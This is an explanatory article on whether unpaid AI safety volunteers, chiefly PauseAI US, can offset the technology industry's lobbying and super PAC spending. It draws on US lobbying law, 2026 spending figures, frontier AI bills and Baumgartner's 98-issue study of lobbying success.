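# Can Unpaid AI Safety Volunteers Offset the Lobbying Money of the Technology Industry?

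## Who lobbies on AI bills, and what do unpaid volunteers do?

Lobbying means trying to persuade legislators, their staff or other officials to act in a particular way on a law or policy. Anyone may lobby in the United States, where the First Amendment protects lobbying as part of the right to petition the government. Technology companies pay professionals to follow bills on artificial intelligence, meet legislators and propose changes to the text. Unpaid volunteers, many of whom fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction, ask their own representatives to limit the technology. Both groups visit the same offices, but the companies have far more money.

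### Who counts as a lobbyist

The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act defines "lobbyist" much more narrowly than everyday speech does. According to the U.S. House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a person is a lobbyist under the Act only if a client pays them, they make more than one lobbying contact for that client, and lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of their working time for the client over any three-month period. A contact can be a conversation, letter or email with a member of Congress, a staffer or a senior executive branch official. The research and planning behind a contact count towards the 20 percent.

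All three conditions must hold, so some paid lobbying work does not require registration. In one example from the guidance, two lawyers at a firm serve the same client. One spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying and speaks to officials, while the other spends 25 percent but speaks to none. Neither is a lobbyist under the Act, so the firm does not have to register, however much the client pays.

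A lobbying firm also need not register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less a quarter for lobbying, and an organisation with in-house lobbyists need not register if it spends $16,000 or less. Above those sums, the firm or organisation has 45 days to register. Registrants file a form for each client with the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, and then file regular reports, according to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, from the Government Accountability Office, which reviews the system for Congress.

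Volunteers fall outside the Act because nobody pays them. Someone who visits six congressional offices in two days to ask for a treaty has lobbied, but the visits don't appear in the federal filings. The filings also omit some of what companies do, because the Act doesn't count lobbying of state governments or "grassroots" lobbying, which means getting members of the public to contact their legislators. States have their own disclosure laws, with different rules.

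Professional lobbyists work directly for a company or trade association, or for an outside firm that takes many clients. People often call the outside firms "K Street", after the road in Washington where many of them once had offices. Quite a few of their lobbyists used to work in Congress. One of them, Greta Joynes, is a former Republican aide who now chairs the telecommunications and technology practice at the firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck. Bloomberg Government quotes her in *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026), a March report on AI lobbyists turning their attention from the White House to Congress.

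### Inside a legislator's office

Volunteers and professionals both spend most of their time with staffers. In a congressional office, the chief of staff manages everyone else and is usually the member's closest political adviser. The legislative director oversees policy work and advises on votes. Legislative assistants work under the director, and each handles a set of subjects. The one who covers technology normally takes the meetings on AI and may well cover several unrelated subjects too. A scheduler controls the member's calendar. Members also have offices back home, where staff mostly help constituents with federal agency problems, such as a late benefit payment.

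A legislative assistant cannot commit a member of Congress to anything. If a visitor asks the member to cosponsor a bill, the assistant typically passes the request up with a recommendation, the legislative director or chief of staff gives an opinion, and the member decides. So even after a very good meeting, a sympathetic staffer usually still has to persuade somebody else. State legislators have much smaller staffs, and in some states they share aides with colleagues, so a visitor is more likely to speak with the legislator directly.

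### A volunteer meeting, from request to follow-up

PauseAI, an international campaign to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, publishes a *US Lobbying Guide* for people who have never lobbied before. According to the guide, every US citizen has at least three congressional offices to approach, those of one representative and two senators.

The volunteer first requests a meeting through a form on the legislator's website, by email or by phone, and calls if two weeks pass without an answer. PauseAI advises allowing four to six weeks between the request and the meeting. It ranks meetings with the Washington office, whether in person or by video call, above in-person visits to the district office, because the policy staff work in Washington.

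The volunteer then looks up what the legislator has said about AI, which committees they sit on, which AI bills they have cosponsored and what else they care about. A legislator who works on labour issues may want to hear about job losses, while one who works on national security may respond better to the danger of terrorists using AI.

The meeting itself lasts about 30 minutes, and PauseAI's sample agenda divides it up as follows:

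| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5 | The volunteers introduce themselves and thank the staffer |
| 10 | They explain the problem, tell a personal story and propose a solution |
| 5 | They make one specific request |
| 10 | They ask about the legislator's views and about activity in Congress |

In the sample script, the personal story comes from a parent who is frightened for their child's future. The parent asks whether the representative will cosponsor a bill requiring evaluations of AI systems above a certain level of capability. PauseAI warns volunteers that the staffer probably won't give a definite answer and will promise to get back to them.

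Following up after a meeting is important. The volunteer sends a thank-you email straight afterward that repeats the request, writes again two weeks later to ask for news, and tries to arrange another meeting after four weeks or more. PauseAI recommends meeting at least a week or two before a vote. It also suggests bringing several people from different backgrounds and leaving a two-page summary, as professional lobbyists do.

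Volunteers can find plenty of ready-made material. Torres (2026), for example, offers a printable briefing and a one-page cheat sheet for a 30-minute congressional meeting, with replies to common objections and advice drawn from more than 140 briefings. Torres made them using resources from PauseAI and ControlAI, another campaign group.

PauseAI's assurance that anyone persistent enough will get a meeting is a little too optimistic. According to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account, when volunteers came to Washington together in April 2026, the organisers could not get a slot with every office they wanted, and some volunteers dropped in to leave papers and ask for a contact. PauseAI also tells readers that a meeting can have a "massive, outsized impact", but it is trying to recruit volunteers, so the claim needs independent support.

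### Who the volunteers are and what they ask for

The volunteers at that April event came through PauseAI US, an American nonprofit that recruits and trains people to lobby on AI. It is separate from PauseAI Global, the international body that, according to PauseAI, manages its main website. Volunteers lead the local groups that do much of PauseAI US's work. In April 2025, PauseAI US advertised the leader role as taking five to ten hours a week.

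On an undated fundraising page, PauseAI US says that by its own count it has founded over 50 local groups in 25 states, held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails. The participant's account of the April event reports about 30 local groups, with a target of about 75 by the end of the year. The two numbers may come from different months, or some of the groups may have lapsed. Either way, the network is small compared with the 435 House districts.

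PauseCon ran from 11 to 14 April, and PauseAI US billed it as its first nationwide conference on grassroots lobbying. Participants trained first and then visited House and Senate offices, and at least sixty people had meetings. Organisers from Boise, Idaho and Anchorage, Alaska gave talks, as well as organisers from New York and California.

They first asked legislators to support an international treaty, above all between the United States and China, to halt the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), and to make a public statement about the risk of extinction. As a more moderate option, they asked for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal that would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI systems. Some participants thought the bill was serious regulation,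 while others thought its sponsors mainly wanted to send a message.

Other requests are milder, and the mildest are rules that would make developers publish their safety plans and report dangerous incidents. PauseAI US sees these as compatible with the treaty. It expects most of its impact to come from changing what politicians will consider, so that moderate measures become easier to pass. This strategy is reasonable, but it makes the group's success hard to judge because almost any new AI law could count as a result of it.

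Other groups, such as HIC, are at an earlier stage. HIC has begun forming volunteer teams in several states and plans to turn to candidates as the 2028 campaigns develop. Its organisers say it is too early to tell whether volunteers will stay involved and run teams without close direction from staff.

Unpaid volunteers are easy to confuse with the paid staff of AI safety organisations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund all employ people to work on AI policy. These employees are on the same side as the volunteers on many bills, but a win by paid staff is weak evidence of what volunteers can do.

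The volunteer movement also mixes paid and unpaid work. In an early budget, the founder of PauseAI US listed salaries as by far the largest cost. Felix De Simone, the group's organising director, booked the April meetings and joined some of them. The participant who wrote the account works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about extinction from AI, but attended in a personal capacity. Volunteer lobbying saves the cost of paying the visitors, but somebody still has to pay for the organising.

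### US frontier AI law in December 2026

No federal statute sets safety rules for frontier AI, but three states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). States have kept regulating AI despite President Trump's warning not to (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). The White House prefers agreements with companies. A June executive order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Six companies signed an industry accord in September, when the vice president praised cooperation over regulation (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). They have since promised to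 hire outside auditors by 31 December, but the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The three serious proposals in Congress are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None has passed, and Democrats take control of Congress in January.

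### Four ways to offset money

Volunteers could make up for a lack of money by being heard, by stopping a bill, by passing one or by shaping its wording. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

Being heard means getting a meeting or a reply. It is probably the easiest of the four to achieve, since a volunteer needs only some time and perhaps a train fare, and legislators have reason to listen to people who can vote for them. But a legislator can listen politely and then do nothing.

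Stopping a bill is easier than passing one. A federal bill has to get through committee and a floor vote in both chambers, and then the president has to sign it or two thirds of each chamber has to override the veto. Opponents only need to block it at one of these steps. This helps whoever prefers current law, and on most AI safety bills that is the industry, because the volunteers want rules that don't exist yet. The positions reverse when Congress considers preemption, a federal measure that would stop states from making or enforcing their own AI rules, because then the volunteers are defending current law. PauseAI US says that 500 of the calls it inspired went towards defeating preemption, but a count of calls doesn't show whether they changed anyone's vote.

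To pass a bill, supporters have to win at every stage. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Volunteers usually ask legislators to cosponsor a bill, but that doesn't get it to the floor. Party leaders decide which bills get floor time, and most volunteers are not their constituents.

The wording of a bill seems to be the hardest thing for volunteers to influence. Arguments over details such as which developers a bill covers and who chooses the auditor continue through months of drafts and amendments, and a company can pay lawyers to take part throughout. The AI developer Anthropic even circulated a complete draft of a federal bill to lawmakers, which leaked in October 2026. No volunteer can offer anything comparable in a half-hour meeting. Hashim (2026), a critic of the draft, argues in *Anthropic's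 weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it harder to keep a dangerous model off the market.

Passing a bill can also be only a partial win. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, passed in September 2025, but *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that it lost safety and liability provisions before passage, after the technology industry lobbied against them.

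## How large is the industry's advantage in money and staff?

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, more than any other big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the same period. That was 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The four companies therefore spent over $13 million on federal lobbying in one quarter.

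The industry's lead in lobbying is very large, though the published totals are a poor measure of how much goes towards AI safety bills. Its lead in election spending is much smaller, because donors who want stricter rules have put up tens of millions of dollars too.

### Federal lobbying

Companies report their lobbying every quarter. The first-quarter figures below come from *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026), and the second-quarter figures come from *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026).

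| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $4.13 million | $3.57 million |
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | $1.02 million | $1.2 million |

The older companies spend the most on lobbying, but the AI developers' spending is growing fastest. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's spending more than quadrupled from $360,000 and OpenAI's almost doubled from $560,000, while Meta's fell by about $900,000. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have together spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it this year.

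Nvidia accounts for a good part of that. The three companies' total rose 23 percent between the second and third quarters, so the second-quarter total was about $6.1 million. Anthropic and OpenAI reported about $3.2 million of it, so nearly half must have come from Nvidia, which sells chips and doesn't compete to build the most capable chatbots. A total for "AI companies" can therefore include a lot of money from firms that a frontier safety law might barely affect.

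Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, reports in *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) that eleven technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million in the first quarter. At that rate, they would spend about $80 million in a year.

Issue One also counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in early 2026, slightly more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet had 88 and Meta had 86. Thirty of the 307 worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies.

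The volunteers have nothing comparable. Those who came to Washington for PauseCon stayed a few days, while the companies' lobbyists are there all year. If each of the 307 lobbyists held one meeting, they would easily exceed the number of meetings PauseAI US has counted in its whole history.

### What the filings leave out and what they inflate

The largest figure for AI lobbying comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, which puts outside firms' earnings from AI-related work at almost $130 million for 2025. Earnings reached a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, 38 percent more than a year earlier. People often mistakenly quote totals like this as the amount the AI industry spends to fight regulation.

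Bloomberg Government found the relevant filings by searching for keywords, which include "robotics", "big data", "autonomous cars" and "smart glasses" as well as "artificial intelligence" and "large language model". Lobbying firms don't have to divide their income by issue, so if a client pays a firm $100,000 in a quarter to work on taxes, trade and AI, the whole $100,000 can end up in the total.

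Some of the money pays for lobbying against AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record labels, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025 and wants Congress and the White House to protect copyright from AI developers. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic or Apple did.

The companies' own filings raise a similar problem, because they cover everything a company lobbies on. In the second quarter, Meta's lobbyists worked on online child safety, privacy and energy infrastructure as well as AI transparency. OpenAI listed copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. Anthropic listed AI safety standards, but also export controls, defence procurement and AI in health care. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline, so some of the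 company's lobbying that quarter was presumably aimed at restoring them.

No filing shows what share of lobbying spending concerns frontier AI safety. Even a tenth of Meta's third-quarter spending would be $590,000, enough to employ several full-time lobbyists on the subject.

Bloomberg Government's total covers only outside firms, not companies' in-house lobbying. Other spending never appears in the filings. Companies don't have to disclose what they pay for advice that falls short of lobbying. For example, TurbineOne, which makes AI for the military, works with the firm Forbes Tate Partners on how to talk about AI, but Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for it, so the fees stay private. Spending on public relations and advertising usually isn't disclosed either.

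Build American AI is a nonprofit connected to the industry's main super PAC network. It runs issue campaigns and "grassroots" organising against stricter AI rules, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of the writer Molly White's election-money tracker. The nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, and the tracker has no figure for what they gave.

The federal figures also give no idea of what companies spent in Sacramento, Albany and Springfield, where the frontier AI laws passed.

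The published totals therefore understate the industry's whole political effort and overstate its lobbying on AI safety. They are good evidence of a trend, since the same companies have filed under the same rules each quarter, and the AI developers' totals have risen steeply.

### The companies disagree

The companies are also often on different sides, so their spending can't simply be added together. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were backing opposing bills in the Illinois legislature. OpenAI's preferred bill, as Munis describes it, would have protected frontier developers from liability even if their AI killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would make developers publish a plan for public safety and child protection and set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure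 at least 50 people.

A volunteer who visited Springfield that month to support SB 3261 would have been on the same side as Anthropic, one of the world's richest AI companies. The count of 307 still includes Anthropic's lobbyists, and every total above includes its spending.

This doesn't make Anthropic a reliable ally of the volunteers, since it develops the systems most of them want to halt. Companies that disagree about liability may still agree on much else, such as wanting one set of national rules. Citation Needed's *Networks* mentions critics who suspect that Anthropic's preferred rules would help its business. They could be right, but a rule that benefits Anthropic can also reduce risk, and the volunteers would probably accept its help on a transparency bill.

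Opinion varies inside the companies too. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers at AI companies, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, have given money to candidates who favour regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to the industry's main super PAC, partly because OpenAI staff revolted.

### Super PACs in the 2026 elections

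Companies and wealthy individuals can also put money into elections through super PACs, which may spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in the 2026 midterms.

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws. Its biggest donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together. Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and supports stronger safeguards. Its best-known backer is Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

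Leading the Future's committees raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on ads and other efforts for or against candidates in 50 races, by White's count. Public First's side spent $26.8 million, according to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026), which uses federal filings up to 11 November. The industry's network outspent Public First by about 1.4 to 1. PaidForPolitics puts the industry's spending slightly lower, at $36.0 million, mainly because it leaves out Building the Future, a committee that Leading the Future's backers set up late in the campaign to help candidates who support data centres.

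That ratio is close to even because Public First spent more than half its money on one race. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's frontier AI law, lost the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million opposing him. Everywhere else, the industry's network spent about $29.4 million and Public First about $11.8 million, a ratio of roughly 2.5 to 1.

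Other totals are larger because they cover more groups. The Next Web's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026) reports that AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) puts spending by crypto and AI super PACs at $250 million, but about $170 million of that was crypto money. The crypto industry, which has a narrower set of demands, therefore spent about twice as much as both sides of the AI fight combined.

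Curi reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races by mid-October, compared with the $37.6 million that Leading the Future's committees spent in the whole campaign. The safety side might therefore have spent more than the industry, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Curi's includes donations by individuals who care about AI safety. A fair comparison would add the political donations of people on the industry side, which are large. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, though nobody can say how much of that gift was about AI.

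### Money promised and money spent

Groups announce much larger sums than they spend. Leading the Future and its affiliates told Axios that they had raised more than $140 million by April (*AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), but White's tracker shows only $80.8 million reaching the super PACs. Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, which discloses nothing, and some may have been promises that donors didn't keep, like Brockman's second $25 million. The network finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank.

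The safety side has a similar gap. Public First Action, the nonprofit that runs the Public First super PACs, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to an article posted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. That is three times what its super PACs later spent. Neither side's nonprofits have to name their donors, so outsiders can't check either claim.

Some of the biggest sums were still unspent in the summer. Meta had put $45 million and $20 million into two committees that were dormant when the online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* listed them in June. Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that shares the White House's dislike of AI regulation, pledged $100 million for the midterms, according to The Nation. *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), by the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, followed 17 committees that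 had raised over $237 million by 12 June and spent $54 million.

Unspent money can still matter, since a legislator may avoid opposing a group that could spend $20 million against them. But some headlines add pledges to money spent on advertising, which overstates how much the industry actually spent.

### Money on the safety side

Public First Action is by far the richest of the groups that want stricter rules. Anthropic gave it $20 million, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) and the article from Lieu's office both report that Anthropic's gift may be used to educate the public about AI policy but not to influence elections. This condition may limit political spending less than it seems to, because a nonprofit that gets $20 million for education can use more of its other income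 on politics.

Guardrails Alliance, a new safety group backed by technology workers, has raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and nonprofit arm. Meta spends about that much on federal lobbying every six months.

Philanthropists have paid for AI safety work for much longer. Curi writes that AI safety groups have been well funded for years, and names the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as one of the funders. She also reports that the foundation has close ties to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic.

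Funding is very uneven. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington nonprofit whose paid staff lobbied Congress for binding safety rules, ran short of money in 2025, and its director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed to the public for donations. PauseAI US also asks the public for donations. A funder can give generously to AI safety research and still leave the people who visit Congress with very little. Election money doesn't help them much either, because money spent on a super PAC's ad in a New York primary doesn't go toward training volunteers elsewhere or booking their meetings.

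### Who is the underdog?

Both sides often say that the other has more money. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit called the Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Public First's super PACs spent $26.8 million, and his own organisation, which is also on the safety side, has a paid chief executive.

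Critics of the safety movement counter that AI safety advocacy is a well-funded campaign rather than a popular cause. They can point to years of foundation grants, Anthropic's $20 million, and the $15 million for one candidate in New York. Some of Trump's allies have attacked Anthropic along with safety advocates from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time, and whose members have long worried about AI.

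Some of the donors reply that they are only catching up. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in effective altruism in New York, told Curi that he began giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He feared a repeat of 2024, when crypto money had a big influence on candidates' positions. The timing partly supports him, since Leading the Future launched months before Public First.

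Much of the disagreement is about how to classify Anthropic. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI developers and a few of their leaders and investors gave to political groups before the midterms. Campaign Legal Center, which works to limit money in politics, groups Anthropic with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz as part of the industry. That makes sense for showing how much a few rich companies and people can spend. In a comparison of who supports and who opposes a particular safety bill, however, Anthropic's money belongs with the supporters'. Counting it both as industry money and as proof that safety advocates are rich gives the wrong answer.

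The critics are right that the safety side as a whole can now afford to compete in elections, but they are much less persuasive about the unpaid volunteers. A foundation grant to a research group gives no money to a volunteer such as a parent with a two-page briefing. AI companies are also unlikely to fund a campaign to halt their own work, so the volunteers' main request probably has far less money behind it than transparency rules do.

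### The gap in hours

Volunteers contribute time rather than money, so the two sides can be compared in hours. One volunteer organiser in Pittsburgh spent two to six hours a week for about 26 weeks, or about 52 to 156 hours in total, building a relationship with a single legislator's office. Giving the same attention to the offices of all 535 voting members of Congress would take about 28,000 to 83,000 hours.

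The six companies' 307 lobbyists would supply about 319,000 hours over the same 26 weeks if each worked 40 hours a week for them. Many surely spend less time than that on AI policy, because lobbyists at outside firms have other clients and in-house lobbyists also work on taxes, privacy and antitrust. The last row of the table shows the result if the average lobbyist spends one day a week on AI policy.

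| Who does the work | Hours a week | Total over 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 535 volunteers, one for each office | 2 | 27,820 |
| 535 volunteers, one for each office | 6 | 83,460 |
| 307 lobbyists, full time | 40 | 319,280 |
| 307 lobbyists, one day a week | 8 | 63,856 |

If the companies' lobbyists worked on AI full time, they would have four to eleven times as many hours as the volunteers would need. If they spent one day a week on it, their total would fall within the volunteers' range, and 535 people with a free evening each week could put in as many hours as the lobbyists of six of the world's richest companies. The one-day figure is only a guess, but it suggests that time is a much smaller obstacle than money.

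These volunteers don't exist yet. PauseAI US has about 50 local groups. If one organiser from each group looked after one office, together they would put in 2,600 to 7,800 hours over the half year, less than 3 percent of the lobbyists' full-time total. Many members of Congress also have no PauseAI US group among their constituents.

The calculation assumes that the Pittsburgh organiser's experience is typical. It may not be, because a less welcoming office might take longer, and organisers who got nowhere are less likely to write about it. The calculation also leaves out the time of the other volunteers who came to the meetings and of the paid staff who trained them. On the companies' side, it leaves out the lawyers, researchers and public relations staff who support the lobbyists without registering. It covers only Congress, not the country's more than 7,000 state legislators.

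A lobbyist can also get more done in an hour than a volunteer can. If she used to work for a committee, she may already know its staff and how it drafts bills, so she can skip the months a volunteer spends getting to know one office. She can answer a technical question about a bill the same afternoon, while a volunteer with a full-time job may need until the weekend.

A sensible lobbyist would concentrate on the committee that has the bill and on the leaders who decide whether it gets a vote, rather than divide her time equally among 535 offices. Volunteers could try to do the same. At the Pittsburgh rate, covering a committee of 50 members would take only 2,600 to 7,800 hours, about what 50 local groups could manage now. But the volunteers would have to live in the areas those 50 members represent, whereas a company can send its lobbyists to any office.

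## Does the side that spends more on lobbying usually win?

The side that spends more on lobbying does not usually win, according to the largest study of its kind. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington for four years and found almost no connection between an organisation's resources and its success. Other researchers have found that money does help in some settings. Even if money predicts little, a group that has none may still have a poor chance.

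### How the 98-issue study worked

Research on lobbying had mostly covered famous fights or bills that reached a final vote. Famous fights are unusual, and most bills fail before a final vote. Baumgartner and his four co-authors wanted a random sample of everything lobbyists were working on, including issues that hardly anyone else had noticed.

There is no list of the issues that lobbyists work on, so the researchers started from federal lobbying reports. They picked organisations at random, giving the busiest ones the best chance, and asked an in-house lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had dealt with. The resulting 98 issues range from permanent trade relations with China to how a federal health programme pays social workers in nursing homes.

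Between 1999 and 2002, researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and asked each one who else was active on their issue. They identified 2,221 important participants, about 40 percent of whom worked in government. For the organisations outside government, they looked up lobbying spending, campaign donations, staff, assets and members.

They then sorted the participants into 214 sides. A side is everyone who wants the same outcome on an issue, whether or not they work together. Most issues had two sides, one that wanted a change and one that wanted to keep the law as it was.

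To decide who won, the researchers checked the outcome at the end of the two-year Congress in which they did the interviews, and again two years later. A side scored 2 if it got everything it wanted, 1 if it got part and 0 if it got nothing. A side that wanted no change scored 2 if the law stayed the same. Everyone on a side received the same score, so a charity that signed one letter scored the same as the trade association that ran the campaign.

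They also used a broader index of success that covered six kinds of change, including changes to the federal budget, private companies' costs and the government's authority. A side that asked for a lot and got it scored higher than a side that asked for a little.

### What the study found about money

Most lobbying for change failed. Policy hadn't changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. Of the other 40, 27 saw a significant change and 13 a modest one. A commentary from the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that 40 percent is a very good success rate given how hard it is to get anything done in Washington, though people often quote the result as proof that lobbyists are ineffective.

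The researchers then used correlations to test whether better-resourced organisations won more often. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that success rises in a perfect straight line with resources and 0 means that there is no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in success that is associated with resources, so a correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1 percent of it (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01).

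None of the correlations for individual organisations reached even 0.10. The ranges below cover both measures of success at both dates.

| Resource of the organisation | Correlation with success | Share of variation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying spending | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0.04% |
| Campaign donations | −0.03 to 0.01 | 0.09% |
| Number of members | −0.04 to −0.01 | 0.16% |
| Recent government officials working as its lobbyists | 0.04 to 0.06 | 0.36% |
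| Business assets | 0.05 to 0.08 | 0.64% |

A factor that explains only one percent of the variation can still matter. Suppose half of all organisations are rich, half are poor, and half win. A correlation of 0.10 between being rich and winning, which explains one percent of the variation, would mean that 55 percent of the rich ones win, against 45 percent of the poor ones. A company with dozens of issues before Congress would gladly pay for that ten-point edge. But the correlation for lobbying spending was much smaller. At a correlation of 0.01, the split would be 50.5 to 49.5.

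Adding up the resources of a whole side made little difference. An index of ten measures, including lobbying spending, hired lobbyists, donations and members, had a correlation of only 0.08 with success. Overall, Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between winners and losers.

The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52 percent of 58 issues, according to *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (Baumgartner, 2008), a lecture given shortly before the book came out. The lecture also reported that the side with more high-level government officials working for it won 78 percent of the time, while the side with larger donations from political action committees, which give limited sums directly to candidates, won 50 percent. *Partners in Advocacy* (Mahoney and Baumgartner, 2014) cites the same 78 and 50 percent figures from the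 book.

The 78 percent comes from only 23 issues, so it is much less certain than it looks. A July 2008 manuscript that is still online has different win rates, so anyone quoting these should check which version they are using.

The campaign against a telephone tax, one of the 98 issues, shows how a rich side can lose. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes how telecommunications companies tried to abolish a 3 percent tax that Congress had introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. The companies had money, a lobbying firm headed by a former White House counsel and the support of nearly 100 groups, including consumer organisations. Nobody organised against them. The House passed their bill in May 2000 with only two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities and time ran out. By the next Congress the budget surplus had gone,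 and the bill no longer had a realistic chance of passing.

### When one side had far more

The two sides of an issue often had similar resources, which could hide the effect of money. Baumgartner and colleagues therefore looked separately at 19 issues on which one side had a large advantage. The richer side succeeded on six of the seven issues where it was defending current law and on five of the twelve where it wanted a change.

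They read this as a sign that the wealthy side tends to win when the gap is big, but there are too few cases to show that. Policy changed on about 40 percent of all the issues, so five out of twelve is about what one would expect if money made no difference. Six out of seven is stronger evidence. But if current law has a 60 percent chance of surviving regardless of money, there is still about a one in six chance that it would survive in at least six of seven cases.

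Their statistical model of all the issues is better evidence that a resource advantage helps. It accounts for other factors, such as the position of the president's administration, and estimates each side's chance of success after two years. The table compares a side near the bottom of the range of resources relative to opponents with one near the top.

| What the side wanted | Few resources (20th percentile) | Many resources (80th percentile) |
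|---|---|---|
| To keep current law | 76% | 94% |
| To change it | 17% | 32% |

So money did help. A well-resourced side that wanted change was nearly twice as likely to get at least part of it as a poorly resourced one. But even the well-resourced side failed about two thirds of the time, and a poorly resourced side defending current law did far better than a well-resourced side trying to change it. After four years, the advantage of having more resources had shrunk for sides defending current law and disappeared for sides seeking change.

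The White House mattered more than either side's resources. If the administration opposed a change, the chance of getting it within two years fell from 24 to 6 percent. If the administration wanted the change, the chance of keeping current law fell from 88 to 29 percent.

### Business against citizen groups

Business did only slightly better than its poorer opponents in some of the most relevant contests. On 16 issues, business interests alone faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations. Business won nine and the coalitions won seven. In the study, a citizen group campaigns for a cause rather than for a trade or profession, so the term includes both the Sierra Club and the National Rifle Association.

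Some of the same researchers later studied this in *Assessing business advantage in Washington lobbying*, by Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues. Penn State's summary of the paper, *Businesses don't always get what they want* (2015), reports that business and citizen groups had about an equal chance of winning when they opposed each other. When nobody opposed them, business groups succeeded 89 percent of the time after four years and citizen groups only 33 percent. This large difference does not show up in the overall correlations. Hojnacki adds that businesses can lose many battles and keep fighting because they have the staff, while citizen groups tend to concentrate their resources on the biggest and most contentious issues.

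The data are over twenty years old and predate super PACs, which appeared in 2010, so they cannot show whether the threat of a $20 million ad campaign changes how a legislator treats a bill. The results for ordinary political action committees (PACs) are also a poor guide to the effects of lobbying spending. Furnas, LaPira and Brock found in *Conflating Lobbying and PACs* that surprisingly few organisations both lobby and have a PAC.

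The original team and a new colleague have gone back to the 98 issues. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues ask whether the winners are still the winners and whether business has gained on citizen groups. Their conference abstract gives no answers yet.

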